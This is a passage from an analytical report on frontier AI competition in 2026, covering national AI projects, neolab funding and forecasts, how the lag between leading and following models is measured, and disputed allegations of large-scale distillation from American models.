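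South Korea is the most determined follower of the group. In 2025 it chose five teams to build national models, aiming for 95 percent of the performance of leading models, and planned to drop the weaker teams in stages. Its companies also make most of the world's advanced memory chips, which gives it bargaining power. Japan supports domestic models on a similar budget, while SoftBank, its best-known technology investor, has put far more into OpenAI. India subsidises access to about 38,000 chips for its researchers and start-ups, which is useful for Indian-language models but far too few for building frontier models.

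The EU plans up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A single laboratory that controlled all of them could train a strong model, but the EU intends to share them among many users. Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, trails the leading developers.

### What a real attempt would cost

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has tried to work out what it would take for middle powers to reach the frontier. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, starts from the Fable shutdown. If frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage, and if the American government may cut off its allies without even meaning to, then a country that wants to be safe needs a frontier model of its own. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

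| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting or taking over computing capacity until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
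| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips and claims only the right order of magnitude. His hardware estimate, which includes a premium for inexperience, is about $50 billion per gigawatt, over a third more than Epoch AI's figure for a typical site. The total is close to the $266 billion in computing purchases that Anthropic alone had committed to by mid-2026. His staff costs look high. Because the project couldn't offer valuable shares, he allows more than $3 million a year for each of 3,000 ordinary employees, ten times the median package that Cottier and colleagues assumed.

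The total may still be too low. Three million Blackwell chips are equivalent to roughly 7.5 million H100s. If OpenAI's capacity triples each year, as its spending on compute did in 2026, it will pass that level during 2027, long before the coalition finishes building.

Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. They could afford $125 billion a year, which is about 0.5 percent of their combined economic output. Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, though it will spend the money over 12 years. But the full $500 billion is more than 20 times the whole EU gigafactory fund and more than 750 times the British unit's budget. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury in the world would agree to pay its share now.

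Getting the chips might be harder than finding the money, because Washington could forbid Nvidia to sell them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to withhold things that American chip production needs, above all the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The threat might persuade Nvidia to lobby for the project, but it would also risk an economic conflict with the country that guarantees the security of most coalition members. Washington could also offer any one of them a good deal to leave.

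A fast follower that stays a few months behind the frontier is useful insurance against short interruptions in access to American models, even if it is useless against a permanent American monopoly. During the 18-day Fable shutdown, any country with a decent model of its own could have used it to keep hospitals and ministries running. Leicht also rejects building a follower. He argues that if the United States keeps the frontier to itself, a follower can't see what to copy and coming second doesn't help, and that otherwise buying American models is cheaper. But he lists some advantages of having one, such as privacy and a little bargaining power.

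Other strategies cost a tiny fraction of $500 billion and are meant to make a cut-off less likely. Leicht suggests that a country could offer an American laboratory a gigawatt of data centres within one to two years in exchange for the same access to models that American customers get. That would give the laboratory its own reasons to lobby Washington for the country. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that allies first pool their supply-chain chokepoints and use them to bargain for access. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, also advises middle powers to seek bargaining power instead of self-sufficiency, and sees their best opening in industrial AI and robotics. None of these strategies would bind an American president who thought national security was at stake.

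### Will states take over once the stakes are clear?

Many people expect governments to take charge of AI once they understand how powerful it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

The events of 2026 are a partial test. By the autumn the American government had seen AI agents break into outside systems and had treated one model as a security threat. It still restored access to that model, ruled out nationalisation and settled for a voluntary accord with six companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. China also made no visible move to merge its laboratories.

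Defenders of the prediction can reply that the stakes aren't clear enough yet, and the dates Aschenbrenner predicted haven't passed. They also have precedents, since the United States took over its railways in 1917 and kept nuclear technology under state control from the start. But it left aircraft, computers and the internet largely to companies, while paying for research and buying the results. AI has followed that second pattern so far.

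A government also has little reason to own a company that it can already command. The Fable order took an afternoon to give the government control over who uses the most powerful system, which is what a takeover is supposed to achieve. Leicht expects a "soft nationalisation", in which the government takes shares and ties the laboratories closely to the intelligence agencies. That is more plausible than a formal takeover, and much of it could happen without a vote in Congress. The signs would be officials with a say in what a company trains, compulsory security clearances for researchers, and government chip orders that take priority over those of other customers.

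### The level at which each group of states takes part

The United States government is not publicly building a frontier model. It doesn't need to, because the leading companies are under its jurisdiction. It could take one over and become a leader faster than any other newcomer, though it would probably lose staff and momentum.

China takes part as a follower through its companies, with state laboratories in a supporting role. It has the talent and the authority to try to build the most advanced AI but does not yet have the chips, and its stated priority is to use AI across the economy.

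South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates can be followers, further behind than China. Japan could join them if it spent more on its own models. Britain and India are mainly holders and customers, although Britain has a small stake in a company that might do better than expected. The EU could lead only as the core of a coalition willing to spend on the scale Leicht describes, and no government has offered to spend that much.

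Most other states can be holders at best. They can download open-weight models and run them on modest hardware, but their access to anything better depends on decisions by the US and Chinese governments.

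## Assessing venture-funded entrants

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with investors' money and rented computers. Unlike Google, neither had an older business to fund the work. Start-ups that want to build AGI point to them as proof that a new company can reach the frontier this way.

### What staying at the frontier costs

Both companies have become very large, but Anthropic is much closer to paying its own way.

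| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Money in hand, end of September | over $130 billion | $132 billion |
| Spending commitments | about $750 billion | $895 billion |
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, before it reported a $567 million loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* attributes part of that loss to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Anthropic also ran short of computing capacity and bought $5 billion of it on expensive short-term contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, so the gap in their sales is less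 certain than the gap in their losses.

In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale and another $26 billion in a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. OpenAI still depends on private investors. It expects to spend $278 billion more than it earns from 2026 through 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, so it will probably have to raise at least $100 billion more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that its annualised revenue at the end of November was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, which could make raising that money harder.

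A newcomer would now need more money to follow this path. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $5.3 billion between them by the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Radical Ventures, an investor in many AI start-ups. OpenAI alone expects to burn more than eight times that amount in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

The two leaders have also reserved much of the available computing capacity. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) is a rough tally of signed contracts at their maximum value. Excluding Microsoft and Meta, all other buyers account for only about $32 billion, or 2 percent.

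Suppliers will take risks for an established customer that they might not take for a new one. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one arrangement in which a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt.

### How many neolabs there are

Neolabs are research-led AI companies that raise large sums before they have a product. Their founders usually come from the leading laboratories, including more than 40 from Google DeepMind.

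*The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that fewer than 35 percent, or at most ten companies, had released anything commercial. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years.

The extra year explains little of the extra money, because Radical's figures imply that about $37 billion of the $40 billion arrived in the most recent year. A difference in scope probably explains more, since Radical assigns only $15 billion to neolabs pursuing general intelligence and the rest to companies with narrower aims.

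One company can also change the total substantially. *The Virgin Unicorns*, a tally of twelve laboratories with nothing to sell, attributes $16.2 billion of its $29 billion total to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded. That amount is nearly as large as the difference between the other two counts. *The Economist*'s total is too small to include both Prometheus at that size and the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised.

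Even the larger count is less than OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026, but that total is growing quickly. In November, Mirendil raised $1 billion to build AI research tools (EconoTimes, *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools*, 2026).

### Six neolabs measured on four resources

A laboratory needs compute, capital and experienced people, and it needs them soon enough to matter. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* contains forecasts of all this for six companies:

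- Safe Superintelligence (SSI), under Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist
- Thinking Machines, under Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer
- Reflection AI, from two former DeepMind researchers
- Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, in which the British government has a stake
- Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean started in August 2026 after 27 years at Google
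- AMI Labs, under Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist

The table gives the median forecast, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets. "Senior staff" means people who previously held senior jobs at the three leading laboratories.

| Company | Compute, end of 2028 (gigawatts) | Capital raised by end of 2028 ($ billion) | Senior staff, August 2027 | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
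| SSI | 0.29 (0.06–1.09) | 12.5 (8–34) | 3 (2–7) | April 2031 (November 2027–July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 (0.01–0.6) | 7.6 (3–18) | 14 (2–31) | October 2031 (June 2028–never) |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 (0.15–1.8) | 8.8 (2–25) | 6 (3–12) | January 2032 (July 2028–June 2041) |
| Ineffable | 0.16 (0.025–0.75) | 4.5 (1.1–15) | 7 (4–14) | October 2036 (August 2029–never) |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 (0.01–1.15) | 6.5 (0.8–30) | 12 (6–26) | January 2038 (June 2029–never) |
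| AMI Labs | 0.028 (0.003–0.21) | 2.6 (1–9) | 2 (0–5) | June 2039 (September 2030–never) |

FutureSearch (2026) counts a company as having a frontier model once one of its models enters the top five of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. An unreleased model also counts if credible reports and at least one independent expert put it on par with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

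The neolabs that have released models are far below that standard. In October 2026, the top five models scored between 54 and 58, while Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 and Thinking Machines' best model 26, according to FutureSearch. The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46.

But a company passes the test even if its model is in the top five only briefly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, ranked third in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) on 17 July. By 6 August, models from OpenAI and Anthropic filled all five places. Moonshot had still passed the test, which the six neolabs are not expected to do for years.

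Thinking Machines' compute and capital forecasts are hard to reconcile. At Epoch AI's price of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the forecast 0.9 gigawatts would cost about $7.7 billion a year, nearly everything the company is expected to raise by then. It has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of systems from early 2027, but the two forecasts are consistent only if suppliers finance much of the cost or sales grow quickly.

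Some of the funding is also uncertain. FutureSearch says Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion, including $2.5 billion from a round in March 2026. But Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026) reports that the chief executive described that money as still being raised in April, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia discusses boosting Reflection investment, computing deal* mentioned only talks in October. Without that round, the total is about $2.1 billion.

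### How far to trust the forecasts

FutureSearch uses AI systems to produce its forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one forecast, on an unrelated question, that took five minutes and cost $8. A rival company's AI gave 8.8 percent where FutureSearch gave 7 percent. The similar results are reassuring, but two systems that read the same web pages can make the same mistake.

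The forecast dates are also unstable. FutureSearch's median date for SSI was early 2029 in August and is now about two years later, although the main news in between was that a rumoured SSI launch didn't happen. The forecast chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 fell from 38 to 8 percent over the same period, which is less surprising because less of the year was left.

So far, only one of the forecasts can be checked against an outcome. In August, FutureSearch gave 25 January 2027 as the median date for Reflection's first large open-weight model, with an 80 percent range starting on 15 October 2026. Beam 1.0 came out on 16 October, one day inside that range.

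The latest dates are also hard to interpret, because FutureSearch's own work on AGI puts superhuman AI at around 2031. If that is right, the index and the companies on it may have changed beyond recognition by 2038, so a forecast of a top-five model in that year means little. The ordering is more believable than the dates, but it favours companies that build the kind of model the index measures.

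### Ways to compete with less

A neolab with a few percent of a leader's compute is unlikely to win by using the leader's methods, so some neolabs are trying different ones. Ineffable wants to avoid relying on human data, which Silver calls a fossil fuel, so it uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error according to a reward. AMI Labs builds world models, which predict how an environment will change rather than which word comes next. Other neolabs work on models that keep learning after release or that write whole blocks of text at once.

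A better method could let a small company overtake a large one, but only if the large one couldn't copy it quickly, because large companies have far more chips to run it on. A neolab would therefore need to keep its discovery secret while using it to raise money. SSI has so far managed to do this. It has about 50 employees, $8 billion and no published model, product or paper.

Reflection plans to publish its weights and become the American alternative to DeepSeek. The US government favours this approach. According to FutureSearch, the White House has exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews, and Reflection has agreements with the Pentagon and 17 national laboratories. But other companies can host Beam without paying Reflection. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million, about 3 percent of what Reflection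 pays to rent one set of chips. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11 percent chance of having the best open-weight model at any point before 2028.

A company that sells tools first makes money sooner. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for adapting models to particular uses, and has released a model called Inkling. FutureSearch considers Thinking Machines the neolab most likely to become a great business without reaching the frontier. Customers want better tools, and the staff who could build a frontier model may spend their time on those instead, which would set back the AGI project.

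The remaining route is to be bought, which Radical Ventures considers the most likely outcome for a neolab, ahead of joining the frontier or closing. Nvidia has invested $800 million in Reflection and in October 2026 discussed several kinds of deal, including buying the company, or hiring its staff and licensing its technology. The month before, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion.

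### Leases, founders and suppliers

Reflection pays SpaceXAI $150 million a month for chips at Colossus 2, under a contract that runs through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Either side can end it on 90 days' notice. At 2025 rental prices, that would rent about 154,000 H100-equivalents, 9 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of that year. Reflection's confirmed $2.1 billion would cover the rent for 14 months if the company spent it on nothing else.

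The exit clause also protects Reflection, which can stop paying if it runs short of money. But SpaceXAI builds competing models and could reclaim the chips during a training run. Anthropic, whose $1.25 billion-a-month SpaceX contract has the same notice period, would be hurt less by losing its chips because it has several other large suppliers.

Founders can leave even faster. Low (2026) reports that Thinking Machines lost Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025 and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz to OpenAI in January 2026, and puts the largest offers to AI experts above $300 million. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, failed, and hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. Most of a neolab's value comes from a few people, so a platform can sometimes get much of what it wants by hiring them instead of buying the company.

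Buyers also risk losing key people. In 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, back to Google. The Information reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

Nvidia invests in more of these companies than any venture-capital firm does, and well over half of a neolab's spending typically goes to computing. Suppose SSI spends 60 percent of Nvidia's $5 billion investment on Nvidia systems. Nvidia would get $3 billion back as sales, so it could pay a share price that an ordinary investor might refuse. SSI would get priority access to scarce chips, which may be worth more to it than the money. But Nvidia's investment is weak evidence that SSI's research works, and a neolab that relies on one supplier for both money and chips could lose both at once.

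### Is backing a neolab a bet against recursive self-improvement?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to automate AI research. FutureSearch argues that if they succeed within a few years, a laboratory that expects to reach the frontier in 2031 or later will never catch up, so people who put billions into neolabs must expect today's methods to stall.

The argument holds only for investors who need a neolab to win on its own, and many don't. Ineffable was valued at $5.1 billion in its April 2026 funding round. Ignoring dilution, an investor who buys shares at that price roughly breaks even on average if there is a one-in-five chance that the company sells for $25 billion, even if the shares are otherwise worthless. The sale could happen well before anyone builds AGI.

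Some companies that weren't winning have still sold for high prices. SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion in February 2026, although PitchBook sees no clear path for xAI to match the leading laboratories in *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). But Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. Radical Ventures warns that the number of likely buyers is shrinking and that some deals to hire a company's team leave little for the company's investors.

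Some neolabs are betting on recursive self-improvement. Recursive and Inherent want models to improve their own design, and Discovery Loop wants to automate the experiments of machine-learning research. Their backers presumably expect rapid progress, and not only from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, which already hedges by backing Anthropic, has also invested in Discovery Loop and Ineffable.

FutureSearch is right about the narrower point that selling a neolab or bringing a new method to maturity becomes less likely if the leaders automate research soon. A sale requires a buyer who still wants human researchers, and a new method takes time to develop. An investor who backs a neolab is betting that the leaders won't automate research before the investor gets paid, which could take two years rather than ten.

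### The Chinese companies that went public

MiniMax and Z.ai turned to the stock market for money while they were still small. Their Hong Kong listings in January 2026 each raised roughly $600 million, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised ten months later.

MiniMax earns much of its money from consumer products, including the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, and most of its sales are outside China. Z.ai mainly installs models for Chinese companies and public bodies. MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai had about $27 million in the first half. At those rates, MiniMax's sales would cover about half of the spending on research compute that Denain and Wu found in its accounts, and Z.ai's would cover about a quarter of its own.

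Z.ai gets a lot for its money. Reflection claims that Beam performs about as well on advanced reasoning tests as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Yet Reflection's rent at Colossus 2 is $1.8 billion a year, more than eight times the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research compute over roughly a year before its listing. The true ratio is smaller, because Z.ai has probably raised its spending since then and Reflection had rented those chips for only a few months when Beam came out. Even so, a company can be a respectable follower for hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

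A stock market listing lets investors cash out without selling the company to a platform, and it lets the company sell more shares later. It also exposes the company to public investors, who can lose patience with research that doesn't make money.

### Who leads and who follows

OpenAI and Anthropic are leaders. Anthropic's position looks more secure because its customers cover nearly all its costs, although it has made commitments on the assumption that their spending will keep growing substantially. OpenAI could fall behind if investors stopped funding its losses.

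Moonshot is a follower that has briefly reached the frontier. MiniMax, Z.ai, Reflection and Thinking Machines are also followers, but further behind. Of the six neolabs, SSI has the best chance of becoming a leader, though outsiders cannot yet tell whether it is even a follower. Ineffable and AMI Labs will matter only if their methods work. Discovery Loop may remain mainly a user of other companies' models.

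FutureSearch gives SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines each about a 10 percent chance of having a frontier model by the middle of 2028. All three depend on how fast the leaders move, so the chance that at least one succeeds is probably closer to one in five than to the 27 percent it would be if their chances were independent. That is high enough to keep watching them, but the next venture-funded leader is at least as likely to come from China.

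## Estimating how fast a late entrant can catch up

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the model was about six weeks behind the best American models on one index and about five months behind on another, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). An investor or a government could draw opposite conclusions from these figures, so it helps to know how analysts measure a lag before asking how an entrant might shorten it.

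### Measuring the lag

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leaders reached the follower's present level. Existing test scores are enough to estimate it. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, so estimating it requires a forecast. The two lags are equal only if the distance between the leaders and the follower stays constant.

Most estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It gives each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and each model a capability *C*, choosing the values so that a model's expected score on a test is close to

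1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model should score 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A test with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well. On the capability scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap seems to have widened a little. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher central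 score, the lag grows to six months.

A separate Epoch AI calculation put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It counted two models as equal if they scored within one point of each other. The 14-month gap was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024. The average includes that long early gap but no models released after December 2025.

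The lags for open-weight and Chinese models differ even though nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. One reason is that the first calculation uses a lenient test. Another is that the open-weight group includes American models such as Meta's Llama, which kept the open-weight lag short before mid-2024, when Chinese models were further behind.

Another approach uses individual tests instead of an index. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. An analysis that applied this method to 17 tests found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret.

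The difference probably arises because developers train on public tests, or on very similar tasks, sometimes unintentionally. The lag on real work could be longer still, because even private tests favour tasks that are easy to mark. But the lag measured on private tests may also be somewhat overstated, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the models' scores.

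| Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023–2025 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Open and closed models, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Open and closed models, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |

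The two results for Kimi K3 differ because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at coding. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index that autumn with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, although the models had not changed.

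Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports DeepSeek's April 2026 estimate that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, which is within the usual range. Four to six months seems a fair estimate of the lag for an entrant that wants to do familiar work, such as routine coding, but I'd use eight to ten months for unfamiliar work.

### The lead that nobody outside can see

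All these figures compare released models, and the leaders increasingly delay releasing theirs. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outsiders got it on 7 April. On 9 June the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity defenders.

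Followers hold models back too, so what matters is the difference:

true lag = measured lag + time the leader holds its model − time the follower holds its own

If a leader waits three months to release a finished model and a follower waits one, comparing release dates understates the lag by two months. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies could account for about one month of the difference.

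For Mythos Preview, scaling01 also estimated how long other developers would take to catch up. If their current trends continue, Moonshot and Z.ai would match it at the end of December 2026, almost nine months after its April launch. The range for Z.ai is 6.6 to 12.5 months. The central estimate rises to about ten months if the count starts in February, when Anthropic's staff already had the model.

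The owner of an unreleased model can still use it for research, while customers get no benefit from it and followers have nothing to copy. But some unreleased models are unfinished, or too expensive or dangerous to use widely, so a high internal score does not always mean a usable lead.

### Copying methods, starting from open weights and hiring

A follower gains on the leaders only if something helps the follower more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If a new method cuts training costs to a third for everyone, that gap remains.

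Published methods let a follower skip much of the research needed to find out what works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed that a model could be trained to reason, several companies did the same within months. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would have to train a model, which might take three months, and by then the leader would have made further progress. Leaders can also copy followers. DeepSeek published the efficient techniques it invented, so its richer rivals could use them.

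An entrant can skip most of this by downloading the best open-weight model, which puts it four to ten months behind the frontier on its first day. It can then adapt that model or use its output to train another. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin training it to answer. However, this approach depends on other companies continuing to publish their weights, and both Meta and Alibaba have moved towards closed releases.

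Hiring researchers from the leading companies gives a late entrant knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. It works best for entrants with a lot of money or an idea that attracts researchers, because the leaders pay so well. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers leave the leaders, but many others move to them.

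### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant copying a stronger model's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns by minimising

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the student's. The student therefore learns how likely the teacher thought each alternative was, as well as which token it chose.

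Companies that sell access to their models show outsiders only the text the models write, so an outsider can train a student model only to predict the tokens that the teacher model actually produced. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data, meaning data that another model wrote.

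The developer first collects prompts, which Lambert considers the hardest part today. The teacher model answers them, ideally including its reasoning. The developer discards poor answers and trains the student model on the rest. The student then improves through reinforcement learning. A teacher can help by writing tasks or grading answers, but the student has to make its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computation.

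DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's output, and its experiments show how well this can work. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
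| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens were enough. The smallest student scores 10 points lower than the largest on MATH and 44 points lower on AIME, so an easy test like MATH can make a weak copy look good.

### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

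Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, partly from account data that matched their staff. It argues that their progress depends heavily on American models and so does not show that export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it competes with these companies and supports the controls.

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model noticeably. The equivalent dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had about 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but on his assumption it would be 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that were enough for the R1 students. That amount would do little for a flagship model in general but could help with a narrow skill.

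The US government made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

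Some of the dates in this advisory are hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek distilled from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025. DeepSeek had already released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The two American models could have contributed only to later versions, so distilling from them can't explain the success of the original R1.

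The advisory also says that Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, and the export-control order kept Fable offline for about half of that time. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher model for K3. Moonshot could have added some Fable data in the last stage of training, but that would be very different from building K3 on it.

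Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters. They have a point, because American companies routinely distil their own models and the practice is not itself illegal. The objection is to the fraudulent accounts and to breaches of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Kimi because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights.

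### How much of the gap distillation explains

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors. Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions on the companies involved, but they accept in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the size of the effect is unclear and disputed.

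Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence for this is limited. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. Savings on a single test can be far larger, but they reflect the test more than general ability.

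A rough calculation converts a gap in compute into months. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple what each operation achieves, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute would then be about 10 months behind. If distillation tripled its effective compute, the lag would fall by about half, to 5 months. Most measured lags lie between these two results, so they don't settle how much distillation helps.

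Lambert is more sceptical because data from the strongest teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, and because reinforcement learning, where distillation helps least, now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most. Platforms such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

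Distillation probably explains a substantial part of how quickly followers match new capabilities. It is unlikely to be the main reason they can build good models at all, because a company needs its own training systems and skilled staff to use the data well.

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call this misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is plausible as the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would need about 2.3 million H100-hours, costing $4.6 million at $2 an hour.

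But many people mistook the figure for the cost of competing with OpenAI. If DeepSeek's final run took 10 to 23 percent of its research compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, that compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries and data. R1 also needed further training on top of V3. The agencies don't estimate what the distilled data would have cost to produce independently, so the amount it would add is unknown.

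### What xAI bought with speed

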